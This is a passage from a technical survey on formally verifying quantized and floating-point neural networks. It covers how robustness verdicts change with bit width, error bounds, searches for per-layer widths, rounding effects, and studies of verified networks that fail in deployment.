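| 20 | 75% (1,252 s) | 30% (1,510 s) | 100% (44 s) | 100% (346 s) |
| 30 | 89% (550 s) | 74% (952 s) | 74% (513 s) | 100% (569 s) |

At distance 4, QVIP took half a second per image on the 8-bit network but left three quarters of the images undecided on the 6-bit network. This is probably because the networks with more bits were more robust, so short distances were far from the borderline cases on which QVIP most often times out. Training each width separately may also have affected the times.

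QVIP can also find the largest distance at which an image is robust. It raises the distance in steps of 10 until a proof fails, then does a binary search between the last two distances. This works because a proof for 5 grey levels also covers 4. The same search wouldn't work for bit widths, because a proof at one width doesn't cover another.

### Verdicts from 6 to 32 bits

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* starts from the C program that runs the network. The developer adds one instruction stating which inputs are allowed and another stating what must be true of the output. ESBMC, a tool that checks programs for errors, then turns the code into a formula and passes it to a solver. The method also handles smooth activation functions by replacing them with lookup tables.

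The study checked its iris and vowel classifiers at every width up to 32 bits. Both are tiny, with 7 and 14 hidden neurons. In the table, "size" is the size of the region of allowed inputs around a typical flower or letter:

| Region | 7 bits | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa, size 40% | robust | attack | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |
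| Iris versicolor, size 40% | attack | robust | attack | attack | attack | robust | robust | robust |
| Iris virginica, size 40% | attack | robust | robust | attack | robust | robust | robust | robust |
| Letter U, size 20 | robust | robust | attack | robust | attack | robust | robust | robust |
| Letter A, size 20 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust | attack | attack |

Several verdicts are non-monotonic. As bits are added, the versicolor region changes from attackable to robust, back to attackable, and then to robust again. An engineer who checked only the three most common widths, 8, 16 and 32 bits, would find the region robust each time and miss the attacks at 9, 10 and 11 bits.

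The paper suggests that these regions are close to the largest the network can tolerate, so a small change in rounding is enough to change the verdict. Most smaller regions got the same verdict at every width.

Not every change in the table comes from the network's own arithmetic. The study also rounds the inputs to the chosen width, so a wider format lets the solver try inputs that a narrower one can't represent. This may be why the letter A becomes attackable only at 14 bits. (Giacobbe and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping their images at 8 bits throughout.)

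The narrowest formats can also look safe because the network's answer hardly ever changes. At 6 bits, all the iris regions are robust, but the format has no bits after the binary point and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the network barely distinguishes one flower from another. One iris region is attackable at every width from 8 to 31 bits and robust at 32. Rounding is already very fine at 31 bits, so the change may be an artifact of the tool.

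The precision of the lookup tables can also affect the verdict. In the study, refining them from one decimal place to two changed one of the 75 vowel verdicts from attackable to robust, so a proof applies only to code that uses the same tables.

Verification time rose with width up to about 15 bits and then showed no clear trend. The study also proved a safety property for 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with hundreds of neurons. Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks, timed out on 13 of them. The networks used 32-bit numbers, with 28 bits for the sign and whole-number part and four after the binary point, so they match Q4 in precision but not in range.

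### How hard the problem is in theory

Verifiers for quantized networks have lagged behind those for real-valued ones, and Henzinger and colleagues offered a theoretical reason. Finding an attack on a real-valued network is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed attack quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Henzinger's group proved that the problem for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that some of those problems are harder than any in NP.

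The proof depends on extremely wide numbers. It starts from logical formulas that contain statements such as "for every value of this variable". With $k$ such variables, there are $2^k$ cases to check. The proof builds a network whose numbers have $2^k$ bits, one for each case, and a requirement that compares the outputs bit by bit, so a single input covers all the cases. With 20 variables, each number has about a million bits. Writing down the width takes only about $k$ binary digits, so the problem still has a short description.

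*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that Henzinger and colleagues' PSPACE-hardness result doesn't apply to ordinary quantized networks. If the precision is fixed, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real-valued networks. This holds both for requirements made of linear inequalities, such as one score being larger than another, and for requirements about individual bits. The PSPACE-hard problem combines a full-precision network, a separately chosen number format of any width, and a requirement about individual bits. The paper adds upper bounds on the difficulty of this problem, for which Henzinger and colleagues had mainly shown a lower bound.

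Alsmann and colleagues say the complexity rises to PSPACE because the language for requirements is richer, not because of quantization. Their results suggest that the unlimited width also matters, because checking requirements about individual bits stays in NP when the precision is fixed.

There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect an 8-bit network to be fundamentally harder to verify than a real-valued one, but Henzinger and colleagues describe a practical reason. A real-valued neuron with the usual activation function has two straight pieces, one flat and one sloped, and the fastest verifiers exploit this. A quantized neuron has a flat step for every value it can output, which makes those methods very inefficient.

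### Limits of a proof

The most obvious limit on these proofs is network size. The largest network in these studies with exact proofs at a width above one bit is the convolutional digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues, which has 2,238 neurons. Even at 6 bits, the only width at which the solver finished, a proof took a median of 3 hours and 39 minutes per image. The benchmark network of Henzinger and colleagues has 52,650 weights and biases by their count, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model is about half a million times larger.

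Most of the bit-vector results also cover only small changes, of one to four grey levels out of 255. QVIP reached 30, but on networks with fewer than 900 neurons. Each proof applies only to inputs close to one image, so proving robustness for every image in a test set does not guarantee it for a new image.

A proof is also harder to check than an attack. Anyone can confirm an attack by running the network on it, but accepting a result of "no solution" requires trusting both the solver and the formula. QVIP's formula is exact, but its commercial solver, Gurobi, uses floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances.

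A robustness proof covers only the bit width that was checked. Proving a narrow network robust and deploying a wider one is unsafe, even though the narrow check can be much faster (18 minutes at 6 bits, compared with nine hours at 10). A few digit images lost robustness between 7 and 9 bits, and the versicolor region also lost it as the width increased. Proving the wider network and deploying the narrower one is no safer, since the versicolor region is robust at 12 bits but attackable at 11.

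A robustness proof for a network at one bit width carries over to another width only with a further argument, such as a limit on how far the two networks' scores can differ. Verifying the deployed width directly may not take longer, since QVIP decided robustness much faster for the 8-bit networks than for the 6-bit ones at most of the perturbation distances tested.

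## Searching for a safe bit width

A proof at one width doesn't carry over to another, so an engineer who wants the narrowest safe width has to check several. Binary search needs fewer checks than testing every width, but it is reliable only if robustness is monotonic in bit width. It tests the middle width, then continues among the wider ones if the test fails or the narrower ones if it passes, so each test discards about half of the remaining candidates.

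### What binary search misses

The hand-built network has thresholds of 4, 2 and 3 in Q1, Q2 and Q3. For the input 3/2 with an allowed distance of 1, binary search first tests Q2, which fails. It then discards Q1 without testing it and tests Q3, which passes, so it returns Q3. This answer is safe because the search verified Q3, but Q1 is also robust and needs two fewer bits.

For the input 9/2 with distance 2, Q2 passes and Q1 fails, so binary search correctly returns Q2. But an engineer who has verified Q2 may then add a bit "to be safe" and ship Q3, which has an attack at 5/2. A search can also select Q3 if the hardware supports only Q1 and Q3 and the search assumes that the widest format passes. It tests Q1, which fails, and returns Q3 untested.

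The same thing would happen with the iris classifier. Its versicolor region is robust at 8 and 12 bits but attackable at 7, 9, 10 and 11. Binary search from 7 to 12 bits would test 9, 11 and 12, then return 12, four bits more than necessary.

A search is therefore sound, meaning it never returns an unsafe width, if it returns only a width it has verified. It is minimal only if it has also tried every smaller width. Scanning upward from the narrowest width and stopping at the first pass meets both conditions. Scanning downward and stopping at the first failure is sound but not minimal. For the input 3/2, it would return Q3, as binary search does.

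The upward scan takes more checks, but many of them are quick. A single successful attack rules out a width, so the engineer can replay attacks from other widths and run new ones before starting an exact solver. If the solver runs out of time at some width, the scan can skip that width and remain sound, but the engineer can no longer claim that the result is the smallest safe width.

Faster searches can work well where someone has measured how often monotonicity fails. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, studied verifiers that split a problem into smaller and smaller subproblems. Each split usually brings the verifier closer to a proof, and on five networks its score never dropped along 72% to 99% of the paths through the tree of subproblems. Ren and colleagues therefore skipped ahead in growing steps and used binary search to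 go back to where the proof first succeeds, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%. An exception to monotonicity only adds work in their method, because every path must still end in a proved subproblem, but with bit widths it can lead to an unsafe network if nobody verifies the width that ships.

### A bound that covers every finer width

Robustness does become monotonic above the width at which rounding errors are too small to change any answer in the region. This width follows from a bound on how errors grow from layer to layer.

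Let $E$ be the largest error entering a layer, which is the largest difference between a value in the quantized network and the same value in the real-valued one. The layer has $n$ inputs of size at most $X$, and $F$ bits after the binary point. Four things can change the result of neuron $i$:

1. **Inherited errors** pass through the weights and contribute at most $\sum_j |w_{ij}|\,E$.
2. **Rounded weights** are each off by at most $2^{-(F+1)}$, so together they contribute at most $nX\,2^{-(F+1)}$.
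3. **The rounded bias** contributes at most $2^{-(F+1)}$.
4. **Truncation** after the shift contributes less than $2^{-F}$.

The activation function doesn't add to the error, because clamping two numbers to the same range never moves them farther apart. If $A$ is the largest row sum of absolute weights, meaning the largest value of $\sum_j |w_{ij}|$ for any neuron in the layer, the error leaving the layer is at most

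$$E_{\text{out}} \;\le\; A\,E + 2^{-F}\left(\frac{nX}{2} + \frac32\right).$$

This assumes that the format's range is wide enough for all weights and that both networks cap their neurons at the same limit. If the network's inputs are exact, $E$ starts at 0. Applying the formula to each layer in turn then gives an output error of at most $C\,2^{-F}$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $F$, so each added bit halves the bound.

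Now let $m$ be the smallest margin of the real-valued network anywhere in the allowed region. An answer is safe when its margin is more than twice the largest score error, so no answer can change if

$$2C\,2^{-F} < m.$$

If this holds at one width, it holds at every finer one, so all of these widths agree with the real-valued network.

In the hand-built network, every format stores the weights and biases exactly, which leaves only inherited errors and truncation. In units of $2^{-F}$, the bound grows as follows:

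| Value | Calculation | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | constant | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 3/2 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 × 1 + 1 | 2 |
| $h_4$ | 3/2 × 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Top output | 8 × 4 + 1 | 33 |

The bottom output is the input itself and has no error, so the margin can fall by at most $33 \times 2^{-F}$. For the input 3/2 with distance 1, the smallest margin is 3 − 5/2 = 1/2. The bound is 0.52 in Q6 and 0.26 in Q7, so it certifies Q7 and every finer format.

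This limits how far the upward scan has to go. The engineer verifies Q1, Q2 and so on individually, and if everything up to Q6 fails, Q7 is safe without a separate check. The argument requires a lower bound on the real-valued network's margin, which takes a separate proof. It also works only where the real-valued network is robust. The network is not robust near 9/2 with distance 2, so no number of bits would satisfy the condition there.

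### What a loose bound costs

The network is exact in Q3, so the bound requires four more bits than necessary. One reason is that it allows for a truncation error at every neuron, although $h_3$ and the top output never have one. Counting only the errors at $h_2$ and $h_4$, which gives the earlier factor of 20, is enough to certify Q6. The other reason is that the bound adds up the sizes of the errors even where their effects cancel. Each doubling of the bound requires one more bit.

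The error bound requires many more bits in a larger network. Suppose a classifier has 784 pixels between 0 and 1, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons with outputs of at most 1, and row sums of 10 after the first layer. In units of $2^{-F}$, the error bound is 393.5 after the first layer, 3,968.5 after the second and 39,702.5 at the output. A margin of 1 would require 17 bits after the binary point. The digit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues has the same layer sizes, but with only 5 bits after the point, its robustness results matched those of the real-valued network on all but 2 of 244 images.

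### Tighter error bounds

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) uses a similar recurrence but keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's error, so errors of known sign can cancel. It proves that quantization changes the predicted class's score by less than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ for every input in a region. A symbolic version writes the limits as formulas in the network's inputs and evaluates them only at the end, which preserves more of the cancellation. If the bound is still too loose, the tool passes the original and quantized networks to an exact solver.

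A simpler method computes the output range of each network separately and subtracts one range from the other. The table compares it with the symbolic bound, before any use of the exact solver, on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. For each width there were 25 tasks, made up of five input points and five values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.4:

| Bits | Separate ranges: average width of the error interval | Tasks proved | Symbolic bound: average width of the error interval | Tasks proved |
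|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 15 | 145.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 5 | 2.58 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 0 | 0.01 | 24 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 25 |

When the error is bounded using separate ranges, the 4-bit network looks closest to the original and the 10-bit network farthest from it. This ranking is an artifact of the method, since the symbolic bound on the 10-bit error is hundreds of times smaller. An engineer who compares widths by an error bound may be comparing how tight the bound is at each width rather than the actual errors. Both bounds are valid, so it is safe to use whichever is smaller.

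The symbolic bound is still slower and proves fewer tasks on larger networks. On a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it proved 88, 130 and 136 of 150 tasks at 4, 6 and 8 bits, and each task took just over a second. With four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved 1, 22 and 27, and each task took about five minutes.

A small $\varepsilon$ for the predicted class also doesn't prove robustness, since another class's score may rise. Proving robustness this way requires error bounds for the other classes' scores too, and a large enough margin in the real-valued network.

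*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tracks dependencies between neurons with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a center plus a sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share noise terms, so subtracting one neuron from an equal one gives exactly 0, which plain interval analysis can't show. A more precise version of the analysis adds linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of noise terms.

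They compared it with QEBVerif's symbolic bound on ten collision-avoidance networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval:

| Distance | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif's symbolic bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Zonotope bounds are better for small regions and the symbolic bound for large ones. At distance 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Almost all of the interval must come from approximations in the analysis rather than rounding, so these bounds are useless for choosing a bit width.

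### A stability condition for equilibrium networks

Some architectures allow a simpler test. An equilibrium network outputs the point at which repeating the same calculation no longer changes the result. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, study a type that has exactly one such point if its stability margin $\mu$ is positive. This margin is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $I - W$, where $W$ is the weight matrix, and is unrelated to the gap between class scores.

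If $\Delta W$ contains the rounding errors of the weights, the stability margin falls by at most $\|\Delta W\|_2$, the largest factor by which $\Delta W$ can stretch a vector. The quantized network is therefore certain to keep a unique equilibrium if

$$\|\Delta W\|_2 < \mu.$$

Li and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 100 hidden units and $\mu = 0.227$. At 3 and 4 bits, $\|\Delta W\|_2$ was 5.36 and 2.66 times $\mu$, and the calculation didn't converge. At 5 bits the ratio was 1.25, so the condition failed, but the calculation converged because the actual stability margin was still 0.045. It also converged at all the larger widths they tried. Quantization-aware training made a 4-bit version converge, with 96.78% accuracy compared with 98.22% for the original.

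For this network, a general guarantee requires more bits than a check of the measured error. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, then $\|\Delta W\|_2 \le n\,2^{-b}$ whatever the actual rounding errors are, where $n$ is the number of hidden units and $b$ the number of bits. With 100 units, this bound is 0.39 at 8 bits and falls below 0.227 only at 9 bits, although the measured value at 8 bits was 0.035. But the bound shrinks with every added bit, so meeting the limit at 9 bits guarantees that all wider versions meet it too, whereas a measurement covers only the version measured.

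The condition guarantees convergence, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks. Li and colleagues also bound how far quantization can move the equilibrium. At 8 bits the limit is 18% of the equilibrium's size, and the shifts in their tests were 3 to 10 times smaller. To prove robustness, an engineer would still have to show that a shift of this size can't change the predicted class.

### A separate width for each layer

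Mixed precision gives each layer its own width, so sensitive layers can have more bits than the rest. The candidates form a grid with one dimension per layer. With five possible widths, a three-layer network has 125 combinations, and a ten-layer network has almost ten million.

Non-monotonicity also becomes harder to avoid, because adding a bit in one place can remove an error that was cancelling another. In the Q1 version of the hand-built network, the error at $h_4$ partly cancels the one at $h_2$. If only $h_4$ uses Q2, its value becomes 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which Q2 stores exactly, so the threshold rises from 4 to 6. The network now misclassifies the input 9/2 without any attack, though it classified that input correctly when every neuron used Q1.

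Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, search the grid with a loop that learns from failures:

1. Find the combination with the fewest total bits that gives the correct class on every input in a list.
2. Verify that this combination gives the same class as the original network throughout small regions around chosen inputs.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the list and start again. Otherwise, return the combination.

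For example, the search for the hand-built network at 9/2, with an allowed distance of 1, starts with only 9/2 on the list. All three formats classify 9/2 correctly, so the loop proposes Q1. The verifier finds the counterexample 7/2, which lies below Q1's threshold of 4. Q2 classifies both inputs correctly, so the loop proposes it next, and the verifier confirms it is safe.

The loop is sound because it verifies the combination it returns. If step 1 finds the true minimum, the result is also minimal. This doesn't require a full proof for every smaller combination, because each of those fails on at least one input in the list. Matos and colleagues search for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines good candidates. For a seven-layer network, they count 52⁷ combinations, or about a trillion. The algorithm found the optimum in all 100 test runs with 750 generations,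 but in none with 50 generations.

CEG4N assumes that the original network is robust in the chosen regions and that using the largest allowed width, 52 bits, in every layer preserves its answers. The second assumption gives the loop a stopping point, but the tool doesn't rely on it for safety. If the loop proposes 52 bits in every layer, the tool still verifies it and reports failure if it finds a counterexample.

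In the experiments, CEG4N chose 2 to 4 bits per layer for small flower and seed classifiers and 5 to 14 bits for collision-avoidance networks. It timed out on digit classifiers when all 784 pixels could change, and succeeded only when at most ten could change. Every completed run accepted the first bit widths proposed, so the experiments never tested whether feeding counterexamples back helps.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen regions, around one input per class. One iris classifier fell from 93.3% to 83.3% accuracy after quantization (perhaps only three flowers, since the dataset is small), although CEG4N had proved it equivalent to the original network in those regions. An accuracy test is therefore still needed.

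### Choosing widths layer by layer

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that chooses a bit width for each layer without searching the whole grid. Quadapter first works backward from the output, computing a safe region for each layer. This is a set of values from which the remaining original layers are certain to produce the correct class. It then works forward, increasing each layer's fractional bits from 1 to at most 16 until everything the quantized layer can output lies inside the safe region. A network with four layers of weights needs at most 64 checks, while the full grid has 65,536 combinations.

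The safe regions are conservative, so the tool can fail even when a solution exists. In a relaxed version, up to a quarter of the neurons in each layer may leave the safe region, except in the output layer. The final check still guarantees the correct class. The relaxed version also starts at 2 fractional bits, because a single bit can be enough for one layer but leave no solution for the next. The table gives the results for digit classifiers, with 250 tasks per network and average total widths from the first layer to the last:

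| Network | Solved, strict | Widths, strict | Solved, relaxed | Widths, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weight layers, 100 neurons | 250 | 6, 3 | 250 | 4, 4 |
| 3 weight layers, 100 neurons | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 249 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 4 weight layers, 100 neurons | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 |
| 3 weight layers, 512 neurons | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 227 | 4, 4, 4 |

The relaxed version used fewer total bits on every network, so the strict version was sound but not minimal, even though it tried every narrower width for each layer. The totals understate the memory saved. In the smallest network, the first layer holds almost 99% of the weights, so reducing it from 6 to 4 bits saves about a third of the memory. The relaxed version also had higher accuracy. On the smallest network, it reached 96.6%, compared with 95.6% for the strict version.

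Each of these tasks concerned a single image, so different images could receive different widths, but a deployed network has to use one set of widths for all images. Quadapter handles several regions at once in another experiment on backdoors, which are small patches that make a network assign almost any image to a class the attacker chose. With 3 by 3 pixel patches, the smallest digit classifier needed 12 and 4 bits on average. That experiment tested a different property, so it doesn't show how many bits robustness on many images would require, but a shared set of widths has to satisfy, in each layer, the region that needs the most bits.

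CEG4N and Quadapter round only the weights and biases, so their proofs don't cover hardware that also rounds activations. Rounding activations can add substantial error. In a small worked example from the QEBVerif paper, the largest error was 0.044 when only the weights were rounded and 0.067 when the activations were rounded too.

Another approach, used in *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022), is to choose widths from the error bound itself. The user sets an error limit, and linear programming finds the fewest fractional bits for each neuron that keep the bound below that limit. Adding bits never makes this bound worse, so non-monotonicity doesn't complicate the search. But these are only the fewest bits that satisfy the bound, and the network may need far fewer to stay within the error limit.

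For larger networks, statistical guarantees take less computation than exact ones. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, takes the most common answer, and derives a distance within which that answer is very unlikely to change. *ARQ* (2024) uses certified robustness to guide the choice of widths in mixed precision. According to the paper, earlier work applied such certificates only after quantization because they take so much computation. At that stage, they can be used to reject a set of widths but not to find a better one.

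An engineer can also keep a narrow network and correct its mistakes while it runs. A method presented at the software conference SPLASH (2025) computes an upper limit on the confidence of any answer that differs from the original network's. Answers with higher confidence must match the original's, so the system checks only the rest and corrects them where needed. This preserves the original's answers without a search for a wider format, but an attack that fools the original network still succeeds.

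## Floating-point formats and the software that runs the network

In fixed point, every bit added after the binary point halves the step between neighbouring values. In floating point, an extra exponent bit extends the range of values, while an extra mantissa bit makes the steps within that range finer. Two formats with the same number of bits can therefore round the same number differently. The same format can also give different results on different software, because the bit width doesn't specify how the computer adds numbers.

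### Range and resolution

A floating-point number has the form

$$\pm\left(1 + \frac{k}{2^p}\right) 2^E,$$

where the $p$ mantissa bits store the integer $k$, the exponent bits store $E$, and one more bit stores the sign. The number 0.7, for example, is $1.4 \times 2^{-1}$, so the mantissa has to store 0.4. FP16 divides the interval from 1 to 2 into 1,024 steps and rounds 0.4 to 410/1,024. Bfloat16 has only 128 steps and rounds it to 51/128. Its error is four times as large, although both formats use 16 bits.

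| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 0.7 becomes | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.69999999 | −0.00000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.70020 | +0.00020 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.69922 | −0.00078 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.6875 | −0.0125 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

In exchange, bfloat16 has a much wider range. It stores 70,000 as 70,144, while FP16 can't represent a number that large. Neither format is a finer version of the other, so a robustness result "at 16 bits" is ambiguous. The two 8-bit formats involve the same tradeoff.

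Even the number of exponent and mantissa bits may not identify the format. Under the general definition that Alsmann and colleagues use, a format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits has a largest value of 240. The common version of E4M3 reaches 448 because it uses bit patterns that this definition leaves out, but some accelerators use a version that stops at 240. An activation of 300 would overflow in that version but not in the common one.

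### Why higher precision can give a worse answer

The numerical analyst Higham, in *The Rise of Multiprecision Computations*, lists as a myth the belief that increasing the precision of a computation makes its answer more accurate. What improves is the limit on the error of each operation. Higham (2013), in *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, writes the rounded value of a number $x$ as

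$$\mathrm{fl}(x) = x(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where $u$ is the unit roundoff. With $p$ mantissa bits, $u = 2^{-(p+1)}$, so each added mantissa bit halves it. But, as in fixed point, the errors of several operations can cancel at one precision and not at the next. The table shows this for $3 \times 0.1 - 0.3$, which is exactly 0 in real arithmetic:

| Format | Mantissa bits | Computed result |
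|---|---|---|
| E5M2 | 2 | −0.0625 |
| E4M3 | 3 | 0 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | −0.00024 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 |
| FP64 | 52 | +0.00000000000000006 |

In bfloat16, both $3 \times 0.1$ and 0.3 round to 0.30078. In FP16, the product rounds down to 0.29980 and 0.3 rounds up to 0.30005. If $3 \times 0.1$ and 0.3 were the scores of two classes, the classes would tie in bfloat16, the second would win in FP16, and the first would win in FP64.

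Adding bits can also have no effect on the result until the mantissa is very long. Panchekha gives the example $(2^{100} + 2^{-100}) - 2^{100}$. Its exact value is $2^{-100}$, but the computed value is 0 until the mantissa has about 200 bits. Agreement between precisions is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. An expression devised by the mathematician Siegfried Rump came out as about 1.1726 in single, double and extended precision on an IBM mainframe, but its true value is about −0.8274.

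Error bounds also need more care in the short formats. Many textbook bounds keep only the terms proportional to $u$ and drop those in $u^2$, which is harmless in FP32. According to *Error bounds that are certain, sharp. . . and whose proof is trustable* (2023), the dropped terms are not negligible in 8-bit formats. In E5M2, $u$ is 1/8. For a chain of ten rounded multiplications, the simplified bound on the relative error is $10u$, or 125%, but the full bound, $(1+u)^{10} - 1$, is 225%.

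### Order, fused operations and the accumulator

Suppose a bfloat16 neuron has three inputs equal to 1 and the weights 256, 1 and −256. The exact sum is 1. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so the order of the additions matters:

1. **From left to right:** 256 + 1 = 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Subtracting 256 leaves 0.
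2. **With the large weights first:** 256 − 256 = 0, and adding 1 gives 1.

FP16 gives 1 in both orders because it can represent 257, but it has the same problem when 2,048 replaces 256, and FP32 has it with even larger numbers. In *Floating point maths*, Grellscheid (2018) shows an FP32 sum that is 1.0 or 0.0 depending on the order, and warns that a compiler may change the order to make a program faster. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order can also depend on the hardware, the library and the number of inputs in a batch.

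A fused multiply-add computes $a \times b + c$ and rounds only once, after the addition. In bfloat16, with $a = b = 1.0078125$ and $c = -1.015625$, the exact product is about 1.015686. Rounding the product first gives 1.015625, so the final result is 0, while the fused operation returns about 0.00006.

The accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, can matter even more. If a bfloat16 accumulator adds up a thousand ones, it gets stuck at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. An FP32 accumulator reaches 1,000, which bfloat16 can store exactly. An engineer could describe both as bfloat16 computations. Wide accumulators are an old idea. Higham (2017) recounts in *A Multiprecision World* that until the 1970s, many computers could add up products at twice the working precision with no extra overhead.

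The IEEE 754 standard specifies how to round each basic operation but leaves many other choices to the implementation. Priest points out in *Differences among implementations* that the same program can give different results on two systems that both follow the standard. Results for functions such as the exponential, which many networks use, also vary between mathematical libraries.

Rounding can change the shape of an activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that it can decrease in FP32. At $x = 15$ it is 0.9375, and at $x = 15.00000286$ it is 0.93749994. The numerator grows by three of the smallest FP32 steps near 15. The denominator should grow by the same amount, but it is now above 16, where the steps are twice as large,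 so its increase rounds up to four of the smaller steps.

### Verified networks that fail when they run

Many verifiers prove robustness for a network that computes with real numbers, but computers run the network in floating point. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such proofs still hold in floating point. They trained one classifier for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, then checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each classifier, they took 32 images that had been verified as robust and adjusted the brightness of each until it only just passed verification. They then searched for attacks on five implementations of the same network, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

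Attacks succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, all within the distance that MIPVerify had certified as safe. The most vulnerable implementation used the Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. It was vulnerable on 7 of the 32 digit images and 25 of the 32 photographs, while each of the others was vulnerable on 1 to 3 of the digit images and 6 to 16 of the photographs.

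Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of robustness, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often proofs fail on ordinary images. It does show that a proof with a very small margin may no longer hold when the software changes. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding errors of both the verifier and the running network.

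They suggest coarser numbers as one solution. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the implementation's error is at most $E$ and

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ recovers the exact result. With steps of 1/16 for both, for example, this removes any error smaller than 1/512. Fewer bits can thus make a network easier to verify, as in fixed-point networks, where integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow.

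Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the gap between the verified and the running network can be much larger if someone designs the network to exploit it. They altered a digit classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and misclassified almost everything in others. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and another had the reverse. A third version responded to the order of the additions:

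| Images per batch | PyTorch, processor | PyTorch, graphics card | Flux, processor | Flux, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on a graphics card, changing only the batch size moved accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the behaviour that depended on precision. All ten caught the order-dependent behaviour in the table, but only four caught a harder version, and none caught the hardest. (The hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, although an allowed order of additions would trigger it.)

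The three-term sum shows why a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can still miss such behaviour. If the verifier adds the large weights first, its interval for the sum contains only 1, the exact result, but a computer adding from left to right returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always give the lowest possible sum.

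These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show that ordinary networks change this much between computers. The risk is greatest when an engineer verifies a network from an untrusted source. A proof can still cover the running network if the network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding exactly.

### Verifying the program itself

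Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, as ESBMC did for the iris and vowel classifiers. Manino and colleagues tested how well current tools do this. They assembled 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, each with a property to prove or disprove. Eight general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3%, and none on the rest. Here are four of the eight:

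| Verifier | Correct | False alarm | Wrongly declared safe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

False alarms waste engineers' time, but a wrong "safe" verdict could lead them to deploy a vulnerable network. The verifiers also scaled poorly, solving on average 42% of the single-layer tasks but only 3% of those about control networks trained by reinforcement learning.

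The number of correct and wrong verdicts also depends on the tool's version. Manino and colleagues ran several releases of ESBMC on the same programs. The 2024 release produced 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, the 2025 release produced 231 correct and 10 wrong, and the 2026 release produced 114 correct and none wrong. An earlier release had produced 295 wrong verdicts because of a programming error.

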